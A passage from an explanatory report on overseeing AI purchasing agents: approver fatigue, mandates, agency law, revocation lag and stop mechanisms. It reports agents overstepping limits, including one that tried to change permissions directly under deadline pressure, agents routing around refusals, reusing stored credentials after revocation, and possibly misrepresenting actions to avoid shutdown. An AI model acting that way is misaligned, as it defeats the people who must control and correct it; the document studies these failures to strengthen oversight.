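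Approvers also need to know why the agent proposed the change. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when people can easily check the AI's output. The request for €46 should therefore show the contract clause and the supplier's email next to the price, so that the approver can compare them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests could also show whether the action is recoverable. For an order, that means stating whether the supplier would have to agree to a reversal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary facts are sometimes outside the request. A third small increase in quantity looks harmless if the screen doesn't also show the first two.

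To reduce deference, the system can hide the manager's decision until the controller has recorded their own. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* likewise recommends that the second nurse checking a medicine work from the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation also reduces overreliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but doesn't eliminate it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* still relied too much on the AI after making their own estimates first.

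Approvers need enough time, and probably shorter sessions. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that a controller should not clear 60 requests in one sitting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. None of these studies tested a specific limit on approvals per hour.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends inserting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Such a test can also show which errors people miss and how much of the check they complete. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight planted problems, but only 55% noticed an incorrect drug. They carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. A count of signatures would not have revealed that most participants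 handled the majority of the problems without doing the check properly.

A company could test approvers by planting a false price or an unlisted address among real proposals, as long as the system never sends a planted change to a supplier. A handful of cases will not measure an approver's detection rate accurately. If an approver catches seven out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. With 35 out of 50, the range narrows to about 56% to 81%. The company can pool results across approvers to reach a large enough sample sooner, which also makes the test less of a trap for one person.

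Finally, approvers must be free to refuse. The practitioners' study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A controller whose bonus depends on keeping the plant running has a reason to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should review the request. An agent should also not be able to get around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a denial, so an agent refused a price of €46 might propose a €6 surcharge instead. The system should send the surcharge request to the controller who refused the price, together with the earlier refusal. The evidence for these measures is indirect, because none of the experiments compared approvers who could refuse freely with those who could not.

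### Hours and delay

Second checks take a lot of time. Westbrook puts each one at six to nine minutes of a nurse's time and calculates that they take about 300 nursing hours a day in one children's hospital. The table applies six minutes per review to the 1,000 order changes from the start of this section. It also shows what happens if the company sends the second reviewer only the 100 riskiest changes, assuming these contain 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

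| Changes with a second review | Hours of review | Hours per wrong change caught, independent reviewer | Hours per wrong change caught, reviewer who misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 24 | 83 |
| The riskiest 100 | 10 | 3 | 11 |

If the less independent reviewer checks all 1,000 changes at €50 an hour, each wrong change caught costs about €4,200. That is worth paying to stop a €12,000 overpayment, but not to stop an order for 80 surplus seals worth €3,200. Checking only the riskiest 100 changes lowers the cost to about €560 per wrong change caught. This saving depends on choosing the right 100, and the second reviewer never sees the five wrong changes outside that group.

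Waiting for an approver can be a bigger problem than the work of reviewing. A six-minute review may take a day if the controller is in meetings, and the supplier may sell the seals to somebody else in the meantime. Westbrook describes patients who wait for pain relief while one nurse looks for another. A company can shorten the wait by naming several approvers and reserving time for them each day, but it should not let them approve the whole queue with one click.

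## Who may authorise an agent's change, and when the authority ends

Careful review does not help much if the approver had no right to decide or the agent's mandate had already ended. An agent's power over an order comes from three separate acts: granting the mandate, approving the individual changes that need approval, and configuring the agent by choosing its model, instructions, tools and data. In a small company one person may do all three.

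### Granting, approving and configuring

| Act | What it decides | Who should do it for the pump seals |
|---|---|---|
| Granting the mandate | Which changes the agent may make, within what limits and until when | The purchasing manager |
| Approving a change | Whether the price may rise to €46 | The manager and the financial controller |
| Configuring the agent | Which model, instructions, tools and data the agent uses | A technician in the IT department |

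The manager should grant the mandate because she answers for the order and knows how long the plant can wait. Thoughtworks recommends a "designated principal" for every agent, a named executive who is accountable for its results. As a warning, it cites a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs handed to an agent in April 2026, with $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. The agent tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a botched form, and according to Thoughtworks it had no designated principal.

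A company can easily overlook how configuring an agent affects authority, because the work looks technical. Under the manager's mandate, the agent may set the quantity anywhere from 2,000 to 2,100 without asking. Suppose a technician leaves the mandate unchanged but replaces the tool with one that treats the same number as units to add. A call with the value 2,050 is still within the mandate, but the order roughly doubles to 4,050 seals and costs €162,000.

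The manager should not configure the agent either. She could point it at a stock list she edits, enter false figures, and use them to justify an urgent purchase. If she also approved the purchase, nobody else would have examined the request or the data behind it. A company too small to give these jobs to different people can at least have somebody else review changes to the agent's configuration.

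An agent should not authorise its own changes. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* points out that an approval record means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. This is one reason to require a passkey for risky changes.

### Why nobody should grant more than they hold

Suppose the company lets the manager accept price increases of up to €5,000 per order on her own. Raising the price of the seals to €46 would add €12,000 to the order, so she needs the controller's approval. If she could authorise an agent to accept any price, she would gain through it a power that the company had withheld from her. She may still let the agent propose €46, because she may propose it herself.

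Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has a similar rule. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. The Restatement is not a statute, but US courts often follow its summary of case law. Under this rule, authority to change prices does not automatically include authority to let somebody else change them. A company should therefore decide which of a manager's powers she may delegate to software. It might, for example, require her to choose new suppliers herself.

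The same limit applies when one agent passes work to another. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that narrower authority doesn't help when false information in an agent's memory leads it to use a permitted tool in the wrong situation.

The ERP system should compare the mandate with the manager's current rights whenever the agent acts. If the company cuts her limit to €2,000 in May, a mandate she granted in April should shrink too. If she leaves, the mandate doesn't obviously end, because the principal is the company. But nobody would be watching it, so the company should suspend it until a successor takes it over.

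### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of a principal and can change the principal's legal position. The American Law Institute distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to take an action when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it taken. Someone has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that person has authority.

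Suppose the company employs a junior buyer, and the manager has told him never to accept a higher price. He writes to the supplier and accepts €46 anyway. He had no actual authority to do this, but the company gave him a title and an email address, and for two years it has paid every price he agreed. The supplier doesn't know about the manager's instruction and can probably hold the company to €46.

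The supplier is in much the same position when an AI agent writes from the same address. It sees a company account that has agreed to changes before, but not the agent's mandate. The agent's own claim to be authorised would not be enough, because the supplier's belief in that authority has to come from the company's conduct. Wee, a researcher on AI assurance who writes for the Society for Computers and Law, treats keeping the account and ordering channel open as that conduct.

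The belief must also be reasonable. A supplier could hardly rely on an agent's acceptance of €46 if the order stated that only the purchasing manager can agree to price changes. The agent's presentation also matters. Thoughtworks argues that an agent called "VP of Procurement" has wider apparent authority than one called "Junior Clerk", even if both have the same technical limits. It suggests that messages identify the agent as a digital assistant with limited capacity. Thoughtworks writes as though courts will treat software and employees identically, but the law is less certain. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes responsibility for an AI agent's actions as unsettled in the United States.

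A company can also become liable by leaving a mistake uncorrected. Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a person who carelessly causes a false belief in somebody's authority, or who knows of the belief and does not take reasonable steps to correct it, may be liable to a third party who acts on it and is harmed as a result. If the agent wrongly accepts €46 and the manager notices, she should tell the supplier at once, before it buys material in reliance on the new price.

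### DeMott's argument that AI is an instrument

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026) that an agentic AI system is an "instrumentality", a tool of whoever uses it, rather than a legal agent. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The definition of agency helps explain why. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) describes agency as consensual and fiduciary, so a legal agent has to agree to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Software has no legal capacity to do either.

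On this view, a company that sends an order change through an AI agent has acted itself, much as if it had posted a letter, and can't escape the change by blaming the software. It also has less recourse against the agent than it would against an employee. A buyer who exceeds his authority breaches a duty to his employer, which can discipline him and perhaps recover some of the loss. An AI agent owes no such duty and has no money. Unless its contract with the software vendor says otherwise, the company will probably bear the €12,000 loss itself.

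Suppliers still have some protection under this argument. According to Wee, DeMott suggests that the doctrines of apparent authority may still apply when an instrument appears to act with authority. English law may reach a similar result on a different basis. Wee cites a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which treats AI as having no legal personality but accepts that a person may be liable for AI-generated statements they have adopted, authorised or held out as their own.

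In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, also treated the user as the one who acts when it lifted an order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity from letting its shopping agent use Amazon's website. Wu explains that the court thought it was the user who gained access to Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. But the case concerned a law against hacking, and the agent ran in the user's own browser. The court left open whether the answer would change if the AI company had more control, so the ruling is weak evidence about a purchasing agent that runs on a vendor's servers.

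Other scholars find agency law more useful. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses it to analyse the problems that arise when an AI agent has discretion or knows things its user does not. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep a hidden influence over the agents they sell. A developer might configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it. Lee would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover this. That might give the buyer a claim against the developer, but it would not obviously release the buyer from a price its agent had accepted.

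### Changing a contract

Once the supplier accepts an order for 2,000 seals at €40, neither side can normally change the terms alone, though the contract may give the buyer a right to make certain changes, such as postponing part of the delivery. Without such a right, if the agent moves the delivery date from 1 March to 1 April in the ERP system and the supplier never agrees, delivery is still due on 1 March and the buyer's records are wrong.

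Under section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the sales law that nearly every US state has adopted, an agreement to modify a sales contract needs no consideration, meaning that neither side has to give anything in return. If that law governs the order and the agent accepts €46 with actual or apparent authority, the company can owe €12,000 more and get nothing for it.

Section 2-209 lets the parties agree in a signed contract that only a signed writing may change it. But an email can count as a signed writing under US electronic-signature law, so a buyer worried about its agent should also specify whose signature it requires. Even a failed modification can operate as a waiver, meaning that a party gives up the right to insist on a term. If the agent writes that delivery on 15 March instead of 1 March will be fine, the buyer may lose the right to complain about the delay. The buyer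 can restore the original date by giving reasonable notice, unless that would be unjust because the supplier has already relied on the later one.

The official comment to the section also requires good faith. A supplier that demands €46 on a Friday evening because it knows the plant will stop on Monday may not be able to enforce the new price. It has a better case if its own steel costs have risen sharply.

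Under these rules, a mandate that covers only the ERP system leaves a gap. Suppose the agent emails the supplier "we accept €46" and then tries to change the order. The enforcement point holds the change for confirmation, and the order stays at €40, but the supplier already has an acceptance. Even if the manager refuses the change, the supplier can still claim the higher price. Sending an email is also a tool call, so it needs its own grant. The agent could send acknowledgments freely, while any message that accepts a price would wait for the same approvals as the price change. A standard line saying that only a formal order change binds the company would help, provided the company doesn't routinely ignore it.

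### Contracts that no person reviewed

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent may also form a contract with a person. This makes it difficult for a company to argue that no contract exists because no employee read the exchange.

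The section prevents a party from using the lack of human review as a defence, but it doesn't make every such exchange a contract or settle whether a supplier may rely on an agent's obvious mistake. It leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, and its drafters had simpler software in mind than a language model negotiating by email.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, set out rules for deciding whose action an automated action is in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). As Wee explains, article 7 first applies any procedure the parties have agreed for deciding this. Without one, the action belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and that person can't disown it solely because the result was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, stops the other party from relying on an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew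 or should have known that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the supplier asks for €46 and the agent accepts €460 because it has misread the decimal point. The supplier should realise that the buyer didn't mean to pay ten times the asking price, so article 8 would probably protect the buyer. Article 8 would help the buyer much less if the agent accepted €46 without the confirmation its mandate required, since the supplier has no reason to know about the mandate.

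The model law has no effect until a country enacts it. Companies can use its approach before then by agreeing with suppliers on how to attribute an agent's actions and how quickly each side must give notice when it narrows an agent's authority.

### When authority lapses

Authority can end even if nobody withdraws it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer consent. A human buyer who learned that the seal supplier had lost its safety certificate would probably stop and ask. An AI agent may never receive the news or may treat it as irrelevant to a date change.

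Wee gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers:

1. At first, the agent checks a live register of suppliers immediately before each order.
2. An update intended to reduce delays lets it use the approval status that the company stored when it first took the supplier on. The update passes technical review.
3. Months later, a supplier fails the company's checks, and the company removes it from the register.
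4. The agent relies on the old status and orders £40,000 of goods from that supplier.

The order is below the limit, and the agent's account and credentials have not changed. But whoever granted the authority did so on the understanding that the agent would check the live register. Wee argues that the mandate should have gone back for review when the update removed this check, rather than after the bad order. That seems right, because for months the agent bought only from suppliers in good standing, and its orders showed no sign that the check was missing.

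The company may also have to pay, because apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A supplier that still receives orders through the usual channel may reasonably think that nothing has changed. Wee cites a 2005 English appeal decision, *AMB Generali v SEB Trygg Liv*, in which the court reasoned that a principal could not withdraw an earlier representation of authority through a change it had not communicated. The supplier's position would be much weaker if it knew that orders required registration and that the company had removed it from the register. The company should therefore notify suppliers when it removes them.

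*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's work can outlast the conditions under which somebody approved an action. If the manager and controller accept €46 because the plant is about to run out of seals, their reason no longer holds when another site sends spares the next morning. In the design Biometric Update describes, an approval expires if the agent does not use it. If the connection fails and the agent repeats an identical request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

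### Tying authority to the last approved mandate

Wee proposes that an agent's authority should rest on the last mandate the company expressly approved. The mandate would record its purpose, limits and safeguards, the version of the system it covers, and which kinds of update may go ahead without further approval. It would also name an owner, usually the person who holds the budget. The owner would have to reconsider the mandate before a technician could release an update that affected a listed safeguard.

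Technical reviewers usually compare an update with the version before it. Ten small updates can each pass such a review and together produce a very different agent, just as repeated 5% increases can add up to a large one when the limit is recalculated from each new quantity. Comparing every update with the approved mandate keeps the starting point fixed. Surapani and colleagues call the wider problem "authority drift", in which an agent's effective permissions become broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the authority originally granted. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky attributes part of it to companies that never review an agent's access once the agent works, though he writes for a security vendor with an interest in the problem.

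Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, develop a formal version of the idea. A grant contains a fixed ceiling on what the agent can ever do, and a "transition envelope" that lists the kinds of change the grant may survive. Within the ceiling, the agent's active authority can rise or fall:

P = P′ ∩ B

Here P′ is the authority the system proposes for the agent at that moment, B is the ceiling, and P is the authority the agent gets, which is the part of P′ within B. Authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if the evidence meets conditions set in the grant. The system suspends the grant if the agent or its task changes in a way the envelope does not list, even if the next action would be within the ceiling.

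In Wee's case, a ceiling of £50,000 per order would have let the £40,000 order through. A transition envelope that did not allow changes to the supplier check would have suspended the agent as soon as the update took effect. But the envelope works only if the monitoring software detects the update, and a technician may not think to report a change that seems to affect only speed.

The ceiling also keeps an agent from earning unlimited authority through good results. After 500 correct date changes, a manager might want to let the agent accept new prices. Under Zhang and Zhang's model, she has to issue a new grant if prices were outside the original ceiling. They point out that the agent often produces the evidence of its own success, and that competence does not show the agent can resist a malicious email.

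### The risk that renewal becomes a formality

If every update required a new mandate, the owner would soon sign without reading. At a company with 40 mandates and a vendor that updates its agent every two weeks, the owners would have to sign 1,040 renewals a year. Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, and budget holders might likewise become less likely to refuse a renewal as more of them arrive. The company would then have recently signed mandates that nobody had properly reviewed, which could be worse than an old mandate that is visibly out of date.

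Wee accepts that reviewing every release would be impractical. She would let a security patch, or a model update that passes the same evaluations, go ahead without renewal. She would require a new decision to remove a supplier check, widen access to payments, change the purchasing objective or pass purchasing discretion to another agent.

This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to recognise which updates matter. The technician in Wee's case was trying to reduce delays and might not have thought of the live register as a financial safeguard. Writing the safeguard into the mandate makes that mistake less likely. The company could also test the safeguard before each release by removing an invented supplier from a copy of the register and checking that the agent refuses to order from that supplier. The test takes little of the owner's time and doesn't rely on the technician's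 judgment about what the update affects.

Some safeguards will never be listed. An older model may have tended to ask about unusual emails, and the manager may have relied on this without realising it. An end date gives her an occasion to review the agent's recent work and decide whether she would grant the same authority again. For a mandate covering routine date changes, a review every few months seems more useful than a signature after every update.

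### When one task turns into another

*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026), published by O'Reilly, argues that an agent may also exceed its mandate while pursuing a legitimate goal, by finding workarounds that the authority for the original task does not cover. Soto proposes that someone outside the agent give fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially, so that the agent does not extend its own authority in order to finish.

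Biometric Update describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a mandate to agree a new delivery date for 2,000 seals, so that the plant does not run out. The supplier cannot deliver before 20 March. The agent finds another firm with 500 seals in stock, plans to cut the original order to 1,500, and prepares a new order for the other 500. Each step helps to keep the plant supplied, but the task has changed from agreeing a date to choosing a supplier. The manager has to decide whether the new firm is acceptable and find out whether the first supplier will agree to the cut.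 If the new order is placed without that agreement, the company may have to pay for 2,500 seals.

With a narrow mandate, the enforcement point would stop the agent because no grant covers a new order. The danger is greater if the same agent also has a mandate to buy cleaning supplies from any approved firm. If the software checks only whether some mandate allows a new order, the agent could use its authority for cleaning supplies to buy seals. Each tool call should therefore identify its task, and the software should check the call only against the mandate for that task. The agent must not be able to choose which task the call names, or it could attach the seals to whichever mandate allowed the purchase.

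An agent can change a task while staying within every limit. An article on Mondaq gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is under the spending threshold and within the agent's substitution rule, yet the user may say that "the usual toner" never covered it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes such disputes to a mismatch between the tasks people authorise, the single operations agents choose, and the combined outcome in which the harm appears. A record can therefore contain dozens of approvals without showing their combined result.

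Requiring fresh authorisation at every small turn would tire approvers again, so the company has to choose which transitions require it. Zhang and Zhang give examples such as moving from drafting a message to sending it, or from browsing to buying. In each case the agent and its tools may be the same, but the next action has consequences outside the company. For order changes, a sensible rule would require a new decision when the agent turns to a different supplier, starts a new order or moves from discussing a term to accepting it. When the agent stops for that decision, it should give the manager the whole plan for the seals, including the cut to the first order, because she cannot judge the 500 new seals without it.

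## Who can stop an agent, and what stopping undoes

Suppose a buyer notices that the agent has raised the quantities on a dozen orders overnight. She doesn't yet know whether the plant needed more parts or somebody sent the agent false emails. She could refuse the next change, suspend the agent's mandate, ask the IT department to withdraw the agent's credentials, or have the agent shut down. All of these limit what the agent does next, but none reverses a change that a supplier has already accepted.

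### Four kinds of stop

| Stop | Who should be able to use it | How fast it works | What else it halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one change | Anyone entitled to approve that change | At once, because the change has not run | Nothing |
| Suspending a mandate | The manager, the controller or any buyer | When every enforcement point has the news, in seconds or minutes | All the agent's work under that mandate |
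| Withdrawing the agent's credentials | The IT security team | When every system has stopped accepting them, which can take longer | The agent's work for other managers too |
| Shutting the agent down | IT staff on duty, and purchasing staff through an emergency button | In seconds, for the agent itself | Everything the agent does, including reading mail |

Suspending the mandate is a suitable response to most suspicions about an agent, because the manager can lift the suspension once somebody has checked the orders. Racioppi lets the principal or a supervising role revoke a Mandato mandate by a signed act. Limiting the power to those two seems too restrictive for an emergency, since both may be asleep when the agent goes wrong. A company could let any buyer suspend a mandate and leave permanent revocation to the principal or the supervising role.

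Withdrawing credentials is the right response to a stolen key, because the thief can use the key without the agent. Withdrawing them also affects every task the agent performs with that key. Surapani and colleagues recommend treating an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that withdrawing the agent's access does not delete the records a later reviewer will need.

An agent's work can continue even after somebody shuts the agent down. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. Somebody cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees that its program has ended, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. Similarly, a quantity change that an agent had scheduled for midnight would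 go ahead even if somebody shut the agent down at ten.

However quickly an agent is quarantined, it cannot recall a request that another system has already accepted. This limit applies even to the chip maker NVIDIA's Sentry hardware, which NVIDIA claims can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Kolt cites an observation that stopping an agent may mean intervening with each of its sub-agents. But stopping all of them can also stop work that should continue. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a second agent to book carriers, and the sales department uses the same one for deliveries to customers. Shutting down the second agent would halt those deliveries too. Zhu and Wang would end only the work that depends on the withdrawn authority and let the second agent continue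 any work it can justify under someone else's authority.

### What the company can still undo

Suppose the plant asks for 2,150 pump seals instead of 2,000, which adds €6,000 to the order, and then finds that it doesn't need the extra 150. The cost of reversing the change depends on how far the change has progressed.

| Where the change is | What the company can do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Refuse it | A few minutes |
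| In flight to the ERP system | Block it, if the ERP system checks the mandate before saving; otherwise find out whether it went through | Minutes, or longer if the system does not answer |
| Recorded but not sent | Hold the message to the supplier and restore the old quantity | A few minutes, plus any approval the correction needs |
| Sent to the supplier | Withdraw the change before the supplier accepts it | A phone call, and perhaps a dispute about which message came first |
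| Accepted by the supplier | Ask the supplier to agree to 2,000 again | Anything from nothing to €6,000 |

Once the supplier has accepted the change, the company needs the supplier's consent to reverse it. A supplier that has not started on the extra seals may agree without charge, but one that has already made them may want a fee or insist on the full €6,000.

A price increase can become binding sooner than a quantity increase. When the plant wants more seals, the buyer proposes the change and the supplier still has to accept it. But when the supplier has asked for €46 a seal, the buyer's order change is itself the acceptance, so the buyer cannot safely withdraw it once it is sent.

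A mistake is therefore easiest to catch inside the company, before the message goes out. An ERP system could hold every order change for ten minutes before sending it, which would rarely matter to a supplier that takes days to reply. The stop button would also have to pause the held changes. Otherwise the ERP system would keep sending changes the agent had recorded before anyone stopped it.

### Revocation lag

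An enforcement point may keep its own copy of the list of revoked mandates, because asking a central server before every call takes time. Until the copy refreshes, the enforcement point still accepts calls under a mandate that the manager has withdrawn. If it refreshes every 60 seconds and the agent makes two changes a second, the number of changes that can follow a revocation is

2 changes per second × 60 seconds = 120 changes

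The average would be about 60 changes, since a revocation is equally likely to come at any moment between two refreshes. If all 120 changes happened and each added €4,000 to a different order, the company could commit itself to another €480,000 after the manager pressed the button.

Refreshing the list every five seconds would reduce the maximum to ten changes. Limiting the agent to ten changes a minute would do the same, and should be enough for most purchasing departments. Even Lemvigh-Müller's 175,000 orders a year come to fewer than two a minute during working hours. A ten-minute hold on outgoing messages would also help, because all 120 changes would still be inside the company when the list refreshed.

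These calculations assume that the refresh works. If the connection to the central server fails, an enforcement point with an old list could accept a revoked mandate indefinitely. Mandato prevents this by making the enforcement point refuse calls when its list is older than a set limit. With a limit of 90 seconds, the agent in the example could make at most 180 changes after a revocation, however long the connection was down.

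The age limit does not shorten the ordinary lag of up to 60 seconds. With the limit in place, a fault in the server that distributes the list also stops every agent that relies on it, including those working properly. A limit of 61 seconds will cause many false stops, because one late refresh triggers a refusal. A limit of an hour would avoid nearly all of them, but it would allow up to 7,200 changes after a revocation.

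A revocation can also fail to reach some enforcement points even though the system reports that it has arrived. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a network with two relay servers, each responsible for four enforcement points. They cut the link between one relay and its four points, then revoked an agent's authority. Both relays confirmed and stored the message. Of the 225 calls that followed, all 112 that went through the four disconnected points took effect, writing files or database entries.

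They repeated this 30 times on each of two separately built networks, with the same result every time. The share of about half reflects how they divided the calls between the relays, so it does not show how often such failures happen in practice. In another test, an AI agent worked through ten tasks twice, and the researchers revoked its authority partway through. When the revocation reached the enforcement points, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it reached only the relays, 344 later calls went through and made 145 changes to files or databases.

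An age limit like Mandato's would probably have caught this fault, because the four enforcement points had stopped receiving updates. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when two conditions are met. Every enforcement point must have confirmed that it refuses the agent's calls, and separate checks on the files and databases must find no new changes during a set period. For purchase orders, the stop screen should therefore show which enforcement points have confirmed the revocation, and somebody should check the ERP system for changes made after the stop.

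### Calls that have already started

The controller may take hours to approve the €46 price. If the manager revokes the mandate at noon and the controller approves the price at two, the change should not go through. In their checklist for new deployments, Surapani and colleagues ask whether revoking a task stops calls that are pending or in flight as well as later ones. They found no standard mechanism for revoking an agent's authority during a task.

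They also propose a test in which a user authorises an agent to query a database for an hour, then revokes the task after 45 minutes. The system must refuse a query at minute 50 and correctly handle any query that was in progress when the task was revoked. In a harder version, the agent has stored its credentials and tries to use them again.

A change that is still waiting is fairly simple to stop. The software can cancel everything pending under a revoked mandate and check the mandate again whenever it releases an approved change.

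A call in flight has already passed the enforcement point, so the ERP system itself has to check the agent's authority. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that a service must do this at the moment it commits a change, since the authority may have been revoked after the agent last checked. In a similar small-scale test, Zhu and Wang found that neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the underlying authority stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the service that would carry it out was also set to reject the old authority. They wrote the test cases themselves and ran them without any outside provider.

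Sometimes the company can't tell whether a call went through. Suppose the agent tries to order 500 seals, the connection times out, and the manager revokes the mandate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the revocation blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. A buyer who assumes it failed and orders the seals by hand may end up with 1,000. Until the ERP system confirms the outcome, the company should count the 500 seals against the agent's quota and tell buyers not to reorder them.

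The duplicate check that Biometric Update describes may not help, because it works only if the agent repeats an identical request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that an agent may react to a timeout by changing the request, splitting it or using another tool. If the agent splits an order for 500 seals into two orders for 250, the check might miss the duplication.

### Why one person should be able to stop an agent

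A sensitive change needs two approvers so that one person's mistake doesn't let a wrong change through. Requiring two people to stop an agent would have the opposite effect, because the agent would keep running if either of them missed the problem. Suppose two people each independently miss 30% of real problems. The agent would keep running in 9% of cases if either person could stop it, and in 51% if both had to agree.

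A wrongful stop is also usually easier to correct than a wrongful approval. The manager can lift a suspension herself, but she needs the supplier's agreement to reverse a price the company has accepted. And a fraudster generally gains less from stopping an agent than from getting a false change approved.

Restarting the agent, unlike stopping it, restores its power to commit the company's money, so the manager should approve the restart. If somebody stopped the agent on suspicion of fraud, a second person should also agree. Otherwise a dishonest manager could undo the controller's stop.

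The main objection is that a wrongful stop can halt production. For example, a nervous buyer might stop an agent because of a harmless email just as it was about to arrange an urgent delivery. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Kolt's warning that ending an agent's work may be costly or impractical when it would cause significant economic loss.

The objection is sound if nobody can take over from the agent. Suppose only one alarm in 20 is real, and a real fault costs €12,000 during the hour it takes to find a second person. Waiting for that person costs an average of €600 per alarm. If buyers can handle urgent changes by hand for €200 an hour, stopping at once is cheaper. But if stopping the agent also stops the plant, at €30,000 a day, the hour costs another €1,250, and waiting would be cheaper.

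The better solution is to make sure the plant can keep running when the agent is stopped. An hour without the agent's order changes should seldom halt production if buyers still know how to make the urgent ones themselves. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends occasionally having human experts do an agent's tasks by hand, to compare the results. That would also keep buyers in practice. The company can limit the damage further by letting most staff suspend a mandate, but fewer people withdraw credentials that several departments rely on.

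A stop should also alert the manager immediately, so that a mistaken one does not last all weekend. It should not expire by itself, because an attacker could then wait for it to end. People may abuse the power to stop an agent, for example to avoid working with it, but the system can record who stopped it and why.

None of this applies to permanently retiring an agent when nothing has gone wrong. That decision isn't urgent, so a company can reasonably require two people to agree on it.

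### What governments ask for

The Canadian guide is for federal departments, but its advice on stopping agents also suits companies. Under the guide, departments should keep a "kill switch" outside the agent and have a plan for recovering from unintended actions. When an agent's owner leaves, they should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless somebody else has explicitly taken responsibility for it. They should also have a clear way to pause an agent whose ownership is uncertain.

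One of the guide's case studies describes an agent that may only draft replies to service requests. During a surge in demand, it also starts triggering closures. The system automatically pauses the agent and alerts the team, and employees reopen the affected requests using a step they have already tested. They also have a one-click stop button, which fits the argument for letting one person stop an agent. But reopening a service request is much easier than reversing an order change, which needs the supplier's agreement.

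For actions that nobody can fully undo, the Government of Canada recommends previews, human approval and clear ways to correct the result. It also wants legal reviews to identify cases where an agent is inappropriate because its actions can't be undone. To show that the safeguards work, it suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix a problem and the number of cases affected. A purchasing department could take the same measurements on a copy of its ERP system and count how many order changes still go through after someone pauses the agent.

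An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to maintain human oversight and recommends that they monitor the whole system, including any agents and tools they use in outside systems. The measures it lists include real-time monitoring, a documented route for escalating problems, and processes that let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. The human oversight criterion doesn't specify how quickly an intervention must work or how many people it should take.

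The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner cyber agencies want people to be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions. An uncertain agent should stop by default and refer the matter to a person. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should automatically restrict the agent's permissions. These measures should not depend on the agent's cooperation, since the agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

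They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. A suspended purchasing agent could still read supplier emails and prepare changes for buyers, as long as it could not alter orders or write to suppliers. But if the agency team suspected that false emails had misled the agent, its drafts would be unreliable too, and buyers should work from the original messages.

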